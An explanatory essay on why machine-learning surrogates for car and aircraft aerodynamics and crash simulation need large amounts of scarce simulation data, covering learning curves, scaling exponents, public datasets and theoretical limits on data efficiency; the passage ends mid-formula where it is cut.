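# Data efficiency in learning physics: why scarce engineering data limits machine learning, and how models can need less of it

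## What it means to learn physics from examples

Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, measures how few training examples a machine-learning model needs to reach a stated accuracy. It matters most where examples are expensive, as they very much are in engineering. Designers of cars, aircraft and other machines want models that predict physical behaviour, such as how air flows round a body or how a chassis crumples in a crash. Such a model learns from cases in which somebody has already computed or measured the answer, and each case takes a long computation or a physical test.

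### One training example

A training example pairs an input with its output. In *DrivAerML*, Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues (2024) describe a public set of 500 such pairs for a saloon car. They started from the DrivAer, a generic car shape that researchers share, and varied it using 16 parameters. The wheelbase, for instance, ranges from about 2.6 to 3.0 metres. Each input is one of these shapes in an airstream of 38.889 metres per second (140 km/h), the same speed in all 500 runs.

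The output includes the average pressure on each of about 8.8 million small patches of bodywork, the average air velocity in about 160 million cells of space around the car, and a few totals. Car makers care most about the drag coefficient, which is the drag force divided by the car's frontal area and by the pressure of the oncoming air (half its density times its speed squared). A coefficient of 0.255 on a car of this size at 140 km/h means a force of roughly 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person. Engineers track changes in steps of 0.001, known as drag counts.

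A computer program produced these outputs, but a wind tunnel could have produced some of them. A tunnel blows real air over a real car, and its operators can change the speed or the wind angle quickly. But they can measure only forces, plus pressures and velocities where they have placed instruments. *Fluid Intelligence* (Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra, 2025) notes that these points are scattered and that some regions, such as the underside of a car, are hard to observe at all. The program computes the whole flow, but every new shape or speed needs a new run, and a typical run for the DrivAerML dataset took around 40 hours on 1,536 processor cores.

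### Solvers and the equations they solve

The program is a solver: it computes physical behaviour by solving the governing equations numerically. Most of these are partial differential equations (PDEs), which relate rates of change in space and time. The equation for the spread of heat is a simple one:

∂u/∂t = τ ∇²u

Here u is the temperature at a point, the left side is how fast it changes, and ∇²u measures how far it is below the average temperature of the point's immediate surroundings. A cool spot in warm surroundings therefore heats up, and the constant τ, a property of the material, sets how quickly. The corresponding equations for air, the Navier–Stokes equations, express conservation of mass and Newton's second law for a fluid. These equations can almost never be solved by hand for realistic shapes. A solver instead divides space into a mesh of small cells, replaces the rates of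 change with differences between neighbouring cells, and solves the resulting millions of algebraic equations together.

Air behind a car is turbulent, with eddies that range from the size of the car down to tiny swirls near its surface. Ashton and colleagues judge that computing all of them for a full-size vehicle will remain impractical for decades, so engineers approximate. Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes, or RANS, computes only the average flow. Averaging the equations leaves a term for the eddies' effect on the average flow. This term has no exact equation of its own, so engineers approximate it with a partly empirical formula called the turbulence model. RANS runs finish in a few hours but are unreliable where air breaks away from the surface, as it does behind a car. Large-eddy simulation, or LES, computes how the large eddies change over time and models only the small ones, which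 takes far more computation. The DrivAerML runs used a hybrid, with RANS close to the bodywork where the air follows the surface and LES where it has broken away.

The word for this difference in quality is fidelity: how closely a simulation matches reality. Higher fidelity usually costs more per run.

Engineers usually simulate solid structures with the finite element method. It splits a chassis, for example, into small elements, assumes a simple pattern of deformation inside each one, and joins the elements at their corners so that the forces balance. A crash simulation repeats this calculation over many short time steps as the metal bends and folds. The output is again a field, here of displacement and stress.

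### Surrogates and neural operators

A solver has to run again whenever the design changes. Even if a designer only moves a wing mirror by a centimetre, the previous run is of little help. A surrogate is a learned model that predicts the result of a solver or a test much faster than the solver or test produces it. In *Operator Learning*, Subedi and Tewari (2025) explain that training a surrogate takes a lot of computation, but each later prediction takes very little, with a small loss of accuracy.

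Some surrogates predict a single number, such as drag. A neural operator is more ambitious. It is a network that maps a whole input field, such as a shape or an initial state, to a whole solution field. The heat equation shows how one works. In a body without edges, the exact temperature at a point after some time is a weighted average of all the starting temperatures, in which near points count for more than far ones according to a bell-shaped curve. For most equations nobody can write such weights down. A neural operator learns them from examples. In the form that Subedi and Tewari give, one layer turns an input field v into a new field whose value at the point y is

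σ( ∫ k(y, x) v(x) dx + b(y) )

where k(y, x) is the learned weight that ties the input at x to the output at y, b is a learned offset, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Stacking several layers lets the network represent relationships that no single weighted average could, which matters because the equations of air flow are non-linear. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the predicted fields lie close to the solver's fields on the training pairs.

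### The learning curve

How close they lie on new cases depends on the number of training pairs, N. A plot of test error against N is a learning curve, and over a wide range many learning curves fit the formula

error ≈ A · N^(−β) + E₀

The constant A sets the overall height of the curve. The data scaling exponent β sets how fast error falls as data is added, and E₀ is the error that more data of the same kind cannot remove.

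The amount of extra data needed to reduce the error depends strongly on the exponent β. Halving the removable part of the error takes four times as many examples when β = 0.5 and sixteen times as many when β = 0.25, so somebody with 500 simulations would need 2,000 or 8,000 respectively. Hutter (2021) notes in *Learning Curve Theory* that theory typically gives an exponent of 1/2 or 1 for simple models with a fixed number of parameters. Deep networks often do worse. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech on increasingly large subsets of their datasets, and found exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35.

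They also found that the formula applies only above a minimum amount of data. With very few examples, a network does no better than a good guess, and its curve stays flat until there is enough data for the steady decline to begin. In their tests, better network designs lowered A but did not change β. Even so, if β = 0.5 and E₀ is ignored, a design that halves A needs only a quarter of the data to reach any given accuracy. A method that raised β would help more, because its advantage would grow as the accuracy target tightened.

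E₀ has several sources. One is a network too small to represent the answer, which a bigger network fixes. Another is noise in the data. The DrivAerML runs, for instance, stopped once the average drag had settled to within about 1.5 counts. The source that matters most in engineering is the gap between solver and reality. For the baseline car, the wind tunnel gave a drag coefficient of 0.255 and the solver 0.274, a difference of 19 counts. When the engineers fitted small air deflectors ahead of the front wheels, drag fell by 13 counts in the tunnel and by 7 in the solver. Ashton and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in set-up, since the simulated car was on an open road and the real one was in a tunnel. A surrogate that copied this solver perfectly would still reproduce the 19-count difference, and car makers want to predict the effect of a design change to within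 one or two counts.

E₀ therefore depends on what the model's predictions are compared with. It can be close to zero when they are compared with further runs of the same solver, but it includes the solver's own error when they are compared with a real car. *Fluid Intelligence* (Ashton et al.) accounts for this by estimating total error as the simulator's error plus a term that shrinks as N^(−β). Under this estimate, no amount of RANS data can train a surrogate to be more accurate than RANS.

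### Why examples alone are never enough

Suppose an engineer tries four settings of a rear spoiler, numbered 1 to 4, and finds that they add 1, 2, 3 and 4 counts of drag. A straight line fits the four points exactly: the added drag equals the setting, s. So does this more flexible curve:

added drag = s + (s − 1)(s − 2)(s − 3)(s − 4)

At each of the four tested settings, one of the brackets is zero, so the extra term is zero and the curve matches the line. Halfway between settings 2 and 3, the line gives 2.5 counts and the curve about 3.1. At setting 5, the line gives 5 and the curve 29. The four measurements fit both equally well. A fifth measurement could rule out one of them, but another curve, with one more bracket, would pass through all five points.

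Most people choose the line because they already have an inductive bias, which is an assumption built into a learner that makes it prefer some explanations of the data to others. Gordon and desJardins start from Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which counts as bias any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their agreement with the examples.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, make the point exact by counting. Suppose a rule assigns a whole number from 0 to 18 to each whole number from 0 to 18, and a learner sees its values at three inputs. The number of possible rules that still fit is 19 to the power 16, about 288 quintillion. At any other input, exactly one nineteenth of these rules give each possible answer. A learner that treats all rules alike has therefore learned nothing about the unseen inputs, however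 it processes the ones it has seen. Results of this type are called no-free-lunch theorems. Experience with earlier problems does not remove this limit, because applying a lesson from old problems to a new one is itself a generalisation and needs its own bias.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) distinguishes procedures that learn from data alone from those that also take in a model, which states the assumptions for the case at hand. In physics, that model can contain a great deal, because engineers often know the governing equations before they collect any data. But the assumptions can be wrong. For example, assuming that drag changes smoothly with the angle of a car's rear window works well until a slightly steeper angle makes the air break away from the glass and the drag jump.

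A bias can also come from other data. Pretraining means training a network first on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning means training it further, briefly, on a small specific one. Training from scratch instead starts with random weights and uses only the target data. *AB-UPT* (2025) tests pretraining on cars, using DrivAerNet, a larger collection of RANS runs that take less compute, before training on high-fidelity data. The hope is that the network will learn roughly how air behaves around a car from the RANS runs, so that the scarce high-fidelity runs are needed only to correct what it has learned.

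### Three things "learning the physics" can mean

The easiest goal is to predict within a known design range, where new cars fall between the cars in the training set. Neighbouring examples on several sides tightly constrain the answer, as they did for the spoiler between settings 2 and 3, where two very different curves disagreed by about half a count.

Predicting outside the range of the examples is harder. At setting 5, the same two curves disagreed by 24 counts. Researchers test this by holding back unusual cases. *GeoTransolver* (2025) reserves a tenth of the DrivAerML cars for testing, and about a fifth of those have extreme drag values that the training set leaves out. This is a fairly gentle test, since even the extreme cars are saloons of the same family at the same 140 km/h. An SUV, or the same saloon in a crosswind, would differ much more from the training data, and DrivAerML contains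 neither. *ELADO* (2026), a collection of test problems for neural operators, warns that good performance cannot be guaranteed on inputs that differ in character from the training data. Adding more examples of the same kind, such as ten thousand saloons in a headwind, would not show a model the effect of a crosswind unless some built-in assumption connects the two.

The third goal is to recover the law itself, and the amount of data this takes depends on how much of the law is already known. If an experimenter knows that a metal bar obeys the heat equation, the only unknown is τ, and one good record of the bar cooling is enough to find it. The result then holds for bars of that metal of any length and starting temperature. If the form of the equation is also unknown, many different equations will fit the same record, which is a worse version of the problem with the line and the curve.

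An ordinary surrogate learns solutions and contains no explicit equation. *Numerical Neural Operator* (2026) concludes that, because a neural operator's training data come from a solver on a finite mesh, it is more natural to regard the network as an approximation of the solver's numerical scheme than of the underlying PDE.

The number of examples a model needs depends on its goal, the accuracy wanted, and the assumptions built into the learner. For the most ambitious goal, one model for many kinds of industrial air flow, Ashton and colleagues estimate in *Fluid Intelligence* that about a million high-fidelity simulations would be necessary. The two car datasets that they describe as among the most widely used hold 487 and 8,000 runs. A firm that wants drag figures for one family of saloons needs far fewer than a million simulations, but it may also have far fewer than 487. The question is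 how large the gap is between the number of examples a model needs and the number engineering can supply, and how much of that gap better methods can close.

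## Why good engineering data is scarce

Engineering firms simulate and test their products all the time, but outside researchers may have little of that data to work with. BMW runs thousands of virtual crash tests every week and has accumulated more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of results, according to Fischer in the company press release *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*. Outside researchers have far less crash data for whole cars. Two large public collections cover three vehicles between them.

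Good engineering data is scarce for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Some data does not exist, because nobody has run the test or drawn the design. Some exists, but its owners do not share it. Some is public but lacks the details needed to use it. Much of the public data is also so similar that additional examples add little.

### The price of one example

Every crash test destroys a prototype, so manufacturers reserve the tests for a small number of designs, according to Mistral, a French AI company that has trained a crash model. The tests are also expensive and slow. *CarCrashNet* (Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites 2010 figures from Toyota, which ran more than 1,600 crash tests a year at three sites. Each test cost about $30,000, or some $48 million a year in total, and took 11 working days to plan and carry out. A test also yields little data for training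 a neural network because, as in a wind tunnel, instruments cover only the places where engineers put them.

In outdoor tests, wind and speed also vary from one run to the next, so two drives under seemingly identical conditions give different results, as Ashton and colleagues note in *Fluid Intelligence*. Engineers therefore need several drives to get one reliable average.

Simulation costs less, but it still takes a lot of computing time. A full-vehicle crash run takes hours on hundreds or thousands of processor cores, according to Mistral, and up to 24 hours for the most detailed models. The engineering magazine DEVELOP3D gives a typical time of 10 to 12 hours on a computing cluster for the standard American frontal test, at 56 km/h (*Luminary launches Shift-Crash, AI for full-vehicle crash prediction*). At 11 hours each, 5,000 runs would take more than six years one after another, and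 over seven months on a cluster that handled ten at a time. Simulations also only approximate a real crash. When Elrefaie and colleagues compared their baseline simulation with published physical tests, the simulated peak force on the wall was about 15% too high and the duration of the force was about 20% too short.

Public aerodynamics datasets get smaller as the price per run rises. *UniFoil* (Kanchi, Melanson and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 500,000 RANS solutions for airfoils, the two-dimensional cross-sections of wings. For three-dimensional wings, the largest datasets hold about 30,000 RANS runs. *HiLiftAeroML* (Ashton, Clark and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,800 LES runs for a complete airliner with its flaps and slats extended. Each run has 300 to 500 million cells and typically used eight nodes of a GPU cluster. *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates*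 (Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of that dataset at millions of dollars of compute, which works out to upwards of $1,000 a run.

Cost does not fully explain the scarcity, since BMW pays for thousands of crash runs every week. A firm pays for a simulation when its designers need an answer about the car they are working on, and it has had little reason to pay for runs that would only fill gaps in a training set. The examples therefore cluster around the designs its engineers already favoured.

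### Few designs and fewer failures

A company can pay for more simulations of an existing aircraft, but only a limited number of aircraft have ever been designed. In *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*, a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, former Airbus chief technology officer Paul Eremenko said that a model would ideally train on millions of aircraft designs to predict what happens if the wing area of an A320 grows by 10%. He estimated that there have been "maybe a thousand designs since the birth of aviation". Most of those designs are inaccessible, and nobody has modelled them in one consistent way.

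This is a guess he made in conversation, and his company, P-1 AI, generates synthetic designs to make up the shortfall. Counting every sub-variant would give a higher number, but even if his guess is ten times too low, the total is still only one hundredth of a million.

How much the number matters depends on what the model has to predict. A bigger wing changes an A320's weight, structure, fuel capacity and landing gear, and the record of how engineers have traded these against each other consists of finished aircraft. Predicting how air flows over a wing requires only wing shapes, which a computer can generate. For *SuperWing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) generated 4,239 wings from shape parameters, without starting from any existing wing. Networks trained on these wings predicted the flow well on two established research designs that were not in their training data, the DLR-F6 and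 NASA's Common Research Model. AircraftVerse, a similar effort led by the American research institute SRI, contains about 28,000 AI-generated designs for whole drones. Eremenko's thousand is therefore much less of a limit for flow prediction than it sounds, but it probably is a real limit for the design of whole aircraft, because generated designs have never had to pass certification or make a profit.

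Failures are scarcer than designs because good engineering prevents them. If one part in 10,000 breaks in service, a firm has to track a million parts to record 100 breakages, and it will try hard to fix the problem long before then. Records of rejected designs are also incomplete. A development programme tries thousands of variants and sells one. The simulation of a rejected variant may survive on a server, but engineers may never have recorded why they rejected it.

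Public datasets often leave out bad designs on purpose. Ashton and colleagues used engineering judgement to choose ranges for DrivAerML's shape parameters that would avoid unrealistic shapes. That is sensible if the aim is to predict the drag of plausible cars. But Eremenko argues for including some examples from the edges of the design space, even designs nobody would want to build, so that a model can learn what makes them bad.

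HiLiftAeroML gives some idea of how much accuracy a model loses when its training data lacks a whole type of behaviour. The better of two networks had a 4.5% error in surface pressure on new cases of the kind it had trained on, but a 49% error at angles of attack (the angles at which the wing meets the air) outside its training range. Extrapolation into stall, where the air breaks away from the wing and lift drops, was also poor. Stall is one of the things a designer of a landing configuration most needs to know about.

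### Locked archives

Nobody outside BMW and its partners can train on the company's petabyte of data. Fischer calls it "a unique foundation for training an industrial AI model", which is a good reason to keep it private, because a rival with the same archive could train the same model. Crash simulations also show in detail how a manufacturer builds its cars, including cars it hasn't announced.

BMW shares much less data than it produces. According to MIT, its researchers built the DrivAerNet++ dataset from base models that Audi and BMW supplied in 2014. *Ground-Wing* (Cenzato, Karch and Luckow, 2026, all three affiliated with BMW) released 770 RANS runs of wings close to the ground, as on a racing car. The largest public set of full-vehicle crashes has about 5,200 runs. Even if "thousands" a week means only 2,000, BMW produces that many in under three weeks.

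Researchers also withhold data. Ashton and colleagues mention an earlier dataset of 1,000 variants of the DrivAer car, which its creators used to demonstrate a surrogate but never released. Elrefaie and colleagues describe a 2025 crash study whose 150 simulations were also never released. Other datasets are public but have licences that rule out commercial use, including *SHIFT-SUV Sample* (2025) and the crash dataset *SHIFT-Crash* (2026), both from the simulation company Luminary Cloud.

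Secrecy hides data from outsiders and also keeps firms from combining it. *The age of physical AI*, an article by Brodsky for IBM, describes engineering data as typically fragmented across proprietary silos. If ten firms each keep 500 runs private, none of them can train the model that all 5,000 would allow, even though every run already exists and has been paid for.

Firms doing military and some aerospace work may not be free to share their data. American export controls cover technical data as well as hardware, and they treat releasing controlled data to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. A firm would need permission to publish such data, and a university laboratory with students from abroad would have trouble using it. Zhou and colleagues list ten public flow datasets. The only one for a combat aircraft has 100 RANS runs, whereas the two for simple airliner-type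 wings have about 30,000 each. Export rules may not be the only reason for this gap, but they make it hard to close.

### Runs without their context

A simulation result is of little use to a network if nobody recorded how the engineer set up the run. The shape of the car is only one input. *Fluid Intelligence* also lists the mesh, the turbulence model, the numerical scheme, the cleanup of the geometry, and the boundary conditions, which fix what happens at the edges of the simulated region and on the surfaces inside it. Because changing the turbulence model changes the equations, Ashton and colleagues conclude that industrial flow simulation has no universal PDE for a network to learn.

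They illustrate this with two public datasets that both include saloon versions of the DrivAer car. The wheels are stationary in the DrivAerML runs but rotate in DrivAerNet++, which also uses plain RANS on a mesh with about a seventh as many cells. The two sets of drag coefficients overlap only partly. A network trained on both, with no record of the set-up, would be given different drag coefficients for nearly the same car and nothing to explain the difference.

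Ashton and colleagues therefore doubted that training on both would give a better model. Zhou and colleagues have since trained on six datasets together, including these two, and found that it helped on new problems despite the mismatch. But they could combine the datasets only because the makers had documented them. They had to reconcile sign conventions, file formats and metadata. To make a car at 30 metres per second comparable with a wing at 300, they also divided every pressure by the pressure of the oncoming air, which requires knowing the air's speed and density.

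In a crash, the way a part crumples depends on what it is attached to. *BAT-NO* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the B-pillar, the post between a car's front and rear doors. It varies the stiffness of the pillar's supports to imitate changes in the surrounding structure, because a network trained on only one kind of support may fail when the same pillar goes into a different car. Data on the pillar alone would not separate the effect of its shape from the effect of the car around it.

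The geometry is often the obstacle. A flow solver needs a watertight surface, and raw computer-aided design (CAD) files rarely provide one because panels have gaps between them and surfaces cut through each other. Ashton and colleagues say that the repairs are mostly manual and can take weeks. Software can instead stretch a new surface over the old one, like shrink-wrap, but this alters the shape slightly. If a firm had kept only the raw CAD files of 500 old designs, one engineer taking a week to repair each would need about ten years.

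### Thousands of variants of a few cars

A public, well-documented dataset can still be less useful than its size suggests. *DrivAerNet++* (2024) describes 8,000 car designs and more than 39 terabytes of data. PhysicsX's *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics* (2026) counts 8,121 shapes in that dataset, all derived from three base cars. Software stretched and bent these cars in many small ways, a process called morphing. The paper also counts 1,994 shapes in the SHIFT-SUV dataset, from two versions of one sport utility vehicle.

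This makes the usual test of a model too easy. If a researcher picks test cars at random, nearly every one has close variants in the training set. PhysicsX searched DrivAerNet++ for the most different pair of cars on opposite sides of such a split, and even these had almost the same proportions, differing mainly in details such as the slope of the bonnet and the angle of the windscreen. PhysicsX has a commercial interest in criticising public data, since it has built a private set of about 20,000 runs from 260 cars. But its counts of base cars in the public datasets agree with what MIT and Luminary Cloud write about their own.

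Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people from a few households, and they have a formula for it. If N examples fall into k families of equal size, the effective number of independent examples is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N/k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between families, as opposed to within them. If ρ = 0, every variant counts in full. If ρ = 1, the members of a family are copies of one another and N_eff equals k. For 8,121 cars in three families with ρ = 0.5, N_eff is about 6. Ten times as many variants would still give about 6, because N_eff can never exceed k/ρ. With the same ρ, the 260 cars in PhysicsX's set would count as roughly 500. The formula is meant for estimating averages and the value of ρ here is only an assumption, so these figures are no guide to the accuracy of any particular network. They do show why more morphs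 of the same three cars soon stop helping a model that has to deal with a fourth.

A firm that only wants predictions for one family is in a better position, since variants of that family are the data it needs. The airliner data supports this. When Ashton, Clark and their co-authors tested a network on larger flap and slat deflections than it had trained on, the error in surface pressure was 4.6%, almost the same as the 4.5% on ordinary test cases.

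Other public datasets are narrow in similar ways. *Going with the Speed of Sound* (Paischer, Cotteleer and colleagues, 2025) introduced Emmi-Wing, a dataset of 29,727 cases of flight near the speed of sound. Every wing is extruded from the same airfoil profile, and the cases vary four dimensions of the wing, plus the speed and angle of the air. SHIFT-Crash varies six properties of one car, a 2010 Toyota Yaris, using a computer model that a university made for the American road-safety regulator. CarCrashNet also includes a Yaris, as well as a Dodge Neon and a Chevrolet Silverado. Its whole-vehicle runs vary the impact speed and, by up to 10%, the thickness of two groups of parts. The Well (2024), a general collection of physics simulations, is far more varied, but it covers subjects like exploding stars and scattered sound waves and has no cars or aircraft.

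| Dataset | Runs | Base designs | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerML | 500 | 1 saloon | Hybrid RANS–LES |
| DrivAerNet++ | about 8,000 | 3 car bodies | RANS |
| SHIFT-SUV | about 2,000 | 2 versions of one SUV | Hybrid RANS–LES |
| SHIFT-Crash | about 5,200 | 1 small car | Finite element, coarse mesh |
| CarCrashNet, whole vehicles | 825 | 3 vehicles | Finite element |
| CarCrashNet, bumper beams | 14,742 | 1 beam assembly | Finite element |
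| Emmi-Wing | 29,727 | 1 wing profile | RANS |
| SuperWing | 28,856 | 4,239 wing shapes | RANS |
| HiLiftAeroML | 1,800 | 1 airliner in 180 settings | LES |
| The Well | 16 collections, 15 terabytes | No engineering products | Varies |

Secrecy does not stop BMW's own engineers from using the company's archive. At a petabyte, the archive is about 700 times the size of SHIFT-Crash, though it may hold far fewer than 700 times as many runs, because file sizes depend on how much each run saves. Much of it also probably consists of near-copies, since a manufacturer develops only so many cars and each new one, as Mistral describes, goes through thousands of iterations with small changes to shape and material. Mistral's own training set is similar, with 40,000 simulations of just eight vehicles. The older runs in an archive like BMW's may also use meshes, material data and solver versions that the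 company has since abandoned. Somebody would have to reconcile these differences before a network could learn from all the runs together.

### Materials testing and weather forecasting

Makers of cars and aircraft at least have solvers they broadly trust. In materials testing, there is often no good substitute for the experiment, however long it takes. A metal part under a repeated load can crack after millions of cycles, at a stress far below what would break it in one pull. To find out when, a laboratory loads a specimen over and over until it breaks. Ten million cycles at 30 per second take almost four days and give one lifetime at one stress. Seemingly identical specimens can last for very different times, so the laboratory has to repeat the test.

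Data on creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under a steady load, are even harder to collect. Engineers may want a steam pipe to last 100,000 hours, which is more than 11 years. Laboratories shorten the test by raising the temperature or the stress and then extrapolate to normal conditions. More computing power does not speed up the test. The results also depend on the specimen's heat treatment and surface finish, so a table of strengths that leaves these out is incomplete, like a flow simulation without its boundary conditions.

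Weather forecasting has plenty of data for machine learning. Storms cross borders and no country can forecast well from its own stations alone, so national weather services have exchanged observations for decades. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has combined past observations with a weather model to reconstruct the state of the whole atmosphere for every hour since 1940. The resulting dataset, ERA5, is free and contains about 750,000 snapshots in one consistent format. Consecutive snapshots are similar, so the effective number is smaller, but the dataset has been enough to train neural networks that match or beat conventional global forecasts on many measures.

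This archive covers only one planet, so it is as narrow as SHIFT-Crash when counted by base designs. This does little harm because every forecast is about that same planet. A car maker, however, wants predictions for its next model, which is not yet in any archive.

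## How many examples a standard network needs

A car maker that wants a surrogate model for its next car has to generate the training data itself, so it needs a rough idea of how many simulations to run. Published results for networks trained from scratch suggest anywhere from about 50 to about a million, depending largely on the task.

### One family of cars

The best-documented learning curve for cars uses the DrivAerML saloons. In *AeroZoo*, Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) trained Transolver, a widely used network for physical fields, to predict the pressure at every point of the bodywork. They trained it on up to 400 of these cars and tested it on 48 others. The network's error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and true pressures, divided by the root-mean-square true pressure.

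With 400 cars, the lowest error was 3.9%. Each doubling of the number of cars, from 100 to 200 and from 200 to 400, cut the error by about 12%. Little else helped. Increasing the network from 20 million to 354 million parameters changed the error by less than 3%, which is within the spread between repeated runs, and using four times as much computing power lowered it by about 4%. The number of cars was the main limit on the network's accuracy, and the dataset has no more cars to train on.

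The data do not show how the curve continues beyond 400 cars. If the formula includes a floor E₀, the best fit has β = 0.61 and a floor of 3.1%. Without a floor, β is 0.18, and the curve fits the results for 100 cars or more slightly better. An error of 3.5% would require roughly 1,300 cars on the curve with a floor and 760 on the curve without one. An error of 2% would require about 17,000 cars on the curve without a floor and would be impossible on the curve with one, because 2% is below the floor.

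The network's error must have some floor, because the solver's averages are noisy. Sharpe and colleagues estimate this noise at about 1.7% of the pressure, with a wide margin of error. That is well below the fitted floor of 3.1%, so either something else also limits the network or the true floor is lower.

An engineer may only need to know which of two variants has more drag, not the whole pressure field. PhysicsX's *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics, Part II* (2026) measures how often a network predicts this correctly, where guessing would score 50%. On the DrivAerML cars, PhysicsX's network scored 70% after training from scratch with 7 simulations and 86% with 12. With 55, it matched a pretrained version that had already reached about 95% with 25. These counts include the few simulations that PhysicsX set aside to decide when to stop training.

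With 12 simulations, the same network's errors were still 21% for surface pressure and 30% for the velocity of the air around the car. Ranking takes fewer examples than predicting fields because only the sign of the difference has to be right, and because errors at individual points partly cancel when the network's pressures are summed into a force. A few hundred simulations can be enough to predict total forces very accurately. *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (2025) reports errors of at most 2% in aerodynamic forces on its aerospace test cases, and its full training set at 0.85 times the speed of sound has 448 simulations.

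PhysicsX's second test vehicle, a production SUV, needed more data. Trained from scratch, the network scored 52% with 7 simulations and 68% with 25, and it did not reach 90% with any number of simulations PhysicsX tried. Even when a network only has to handle variants of a single vehicle, the number of simulations needed for one vehicle is a poor guide to the number needed for another.

### Airfoils, simple equations and mixed shapes

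Much research on surrogates uses problems that take less computation to simulate. AirfRANS is a public set of 1,000 two-dimensional RANS runs of airfoils at angles of attack from −5° to 15°. Its full setting, used in *Architecture-Aware Mixed Precision for Replica-Exchange Training of Geometry-Aware Neural Operators* (2026), has 800 runs for training and 200 for testing. The scarce setting has only 200 runs for training and validation together. *Towards scalable surrogate models based on Neural Fields* (2025) uses the scarce setting, which it treats as typical of industry. Moving from 200 runs to 800 would halve the error if β were 0.5, but would cut it by only 22% if β were 0.18. An earlier paper, *Deep Learning Methods for Reynolds-Averaged Navier-Stokes Simulations of Airfoil Flows* (2018), used more data, with around 5,000 samples for a typical training run, drawn from 1,505 airfoil shapes.

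Researchers often test neural operators on equations that describe change over time in a simple box. Each example is a trajectory, meaning a starting state and everything that follows from it. In *PENCO*, Bamdad, Eshaghi and colleagues (2025) write that purely data-driven operators often rely on about 2,000 to 5,000 trajectories to reach stable accuracy. They mention this range in passing, to motivate a method that adds physical equations to the training, so it is a rule of thumb, not a measurement. A trajectory also holds more data than a single steady flow. In one of their test problems, each trajectory has 100 time steps, so 2,000 of them would contain 200,000 snapshots. A solver can produce that many on their grid of 32 cells a side, but nobody could do so for a full car at 160 million cells.

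A network needs more examples when the problems vary more. Sharpe and colleagues also built a dataset of flows around aircraft, cars, machine parts and other bodies in eight kinds of enclosure, from open boxes to ducts. After training on 2,011 of these problems, the best network still had an average velocity error of 8.2% of the inlet speed. The network had learned a lot, since assuming the same velocity everywhere gave an error of 44%, but its error was about six times the change that a finer solver mesh would make.

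Another network, GeoTransolver, had an error of 15.2% on the same problems when its input included the inlets, outlets and walls. Without them, it memorised its training cases and had an error of 89.8%. Extra examples can't make up for set-up details that are missing from the input.

### What it takes to halve an error

If we ignore the floor, reducing the error by a factor of r takes r^(1/β) times as many examples. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times the data when β = 0.5 and about 5 times (2^2.33) when β = 0.43. The difference grows with each halving, so a network trained on 1,000 examples would need 64,000 to halve its error three times when β = 0.5, and about 126,000 when β = 0.43.

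| β | Origin | Data for half the error | Data for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | Car pressure, only the error above the floor | 3.1 times | 44 times |
| 0.5 | Ceiling from statistical learning theory | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.43 | Poseidon, a network for many simulated flows | 5 times | about 210 times |
| 0.18 | Car pressure, assuming no floor | 47 times | about 360,000 times |

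The figure of a million simulations for industrial air flow comes from this arithmetic. Ashton and colleagues took β = 0.43 from the published results for Poseidon, which had reached an error of 9% with 80,000 samples. With that exponent, reducing the error to their target of 3% takes about 13 times the data, or 1.02 million samples. They separately counted the shapes and flow conditions that such a model would have to cover, which gave 2.25 million. The two estimates are of the same order of magnitude, but Poseidon works on regular grids, not detailed car bodies, so its exponent or starting error may not apply.

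Ashton and colleagues cite 0.5 as the theoretical ceiling for β. This is the rate at which random errors average out, so the mean of four noisy measurements is twice as accurate as one measurement. The 0.61 for cars is above this ceiling, but it is imprecise. It is based on 12 points, and it rose to 0.76 when Sharpe and colleagues left out the smallest training set.

### How bad it could be in theory

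The simplest way to cover a range of designs is to try every combination of parameter values. With ten values for each parameter, 6 parameters require 10⁶ runs and 21 parameters require 10²¹. At 2,000 runs a week, the first set would take almost ten years and the second about 700,000 times the age of the universe.

Engineers generally don't run such grids. *DrivAerStar* (Qiu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) varied 20 shape parameters over 12,000 RANS runs across three body styles. A full grid with only two values per parameter would have needed over a million runs for each style. The paper instead used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the values of each parameter evenly over the runs without trying every combination.

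This can work because the results change smoothly, so that each run also says something about nearby designs. Kovachki, Lanthaler and Mhaskar (2024), in *Data Complexity Estimates for Operator Learning*, prove a limit on how much smoothness alone can help. Suppose that a result depends on d parameters and that all anybody knows about it is that its first k derivatives stay below some bound. For any learning method and any choice of n runs, there is a function of this kind on which the error is at least

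C · n^(−k/d)

where C does not depend on n. The reason is much the same as with the spoiler measurements that fitted both a line and a curve. Divide the space of designs into twice as many small cubes as there are runs. At least half the cubes contain no run, and a function could have a bump in any of them without disturbing the data. No method can tell whether the bumps are there. The limit on the derivatives restricts how high a bump of that width can be, and working out the height gives the formula.

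In the worst case, therefore, β cannot exceed k/d. With two bounded derivatives and 6 parameters, this limit is 1/3, and halving the error takes 8 times the data. With 21 parameters, the limit is about 0.095, and halving the error takes roughly 1,400 times the data.

A neural operator faces a harder problem still. Its input is a whole field, which no finite list of numbers describes exactly, so d has no upper limit. *Operator learning with PCA-Net* (2023) treats the resulting difficulty as the familiar curse of dimensionality with d taken to infinity. Kovachki and colleagues prove that the error in the worst case then falls no faster than

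C · (log n)^(−p)

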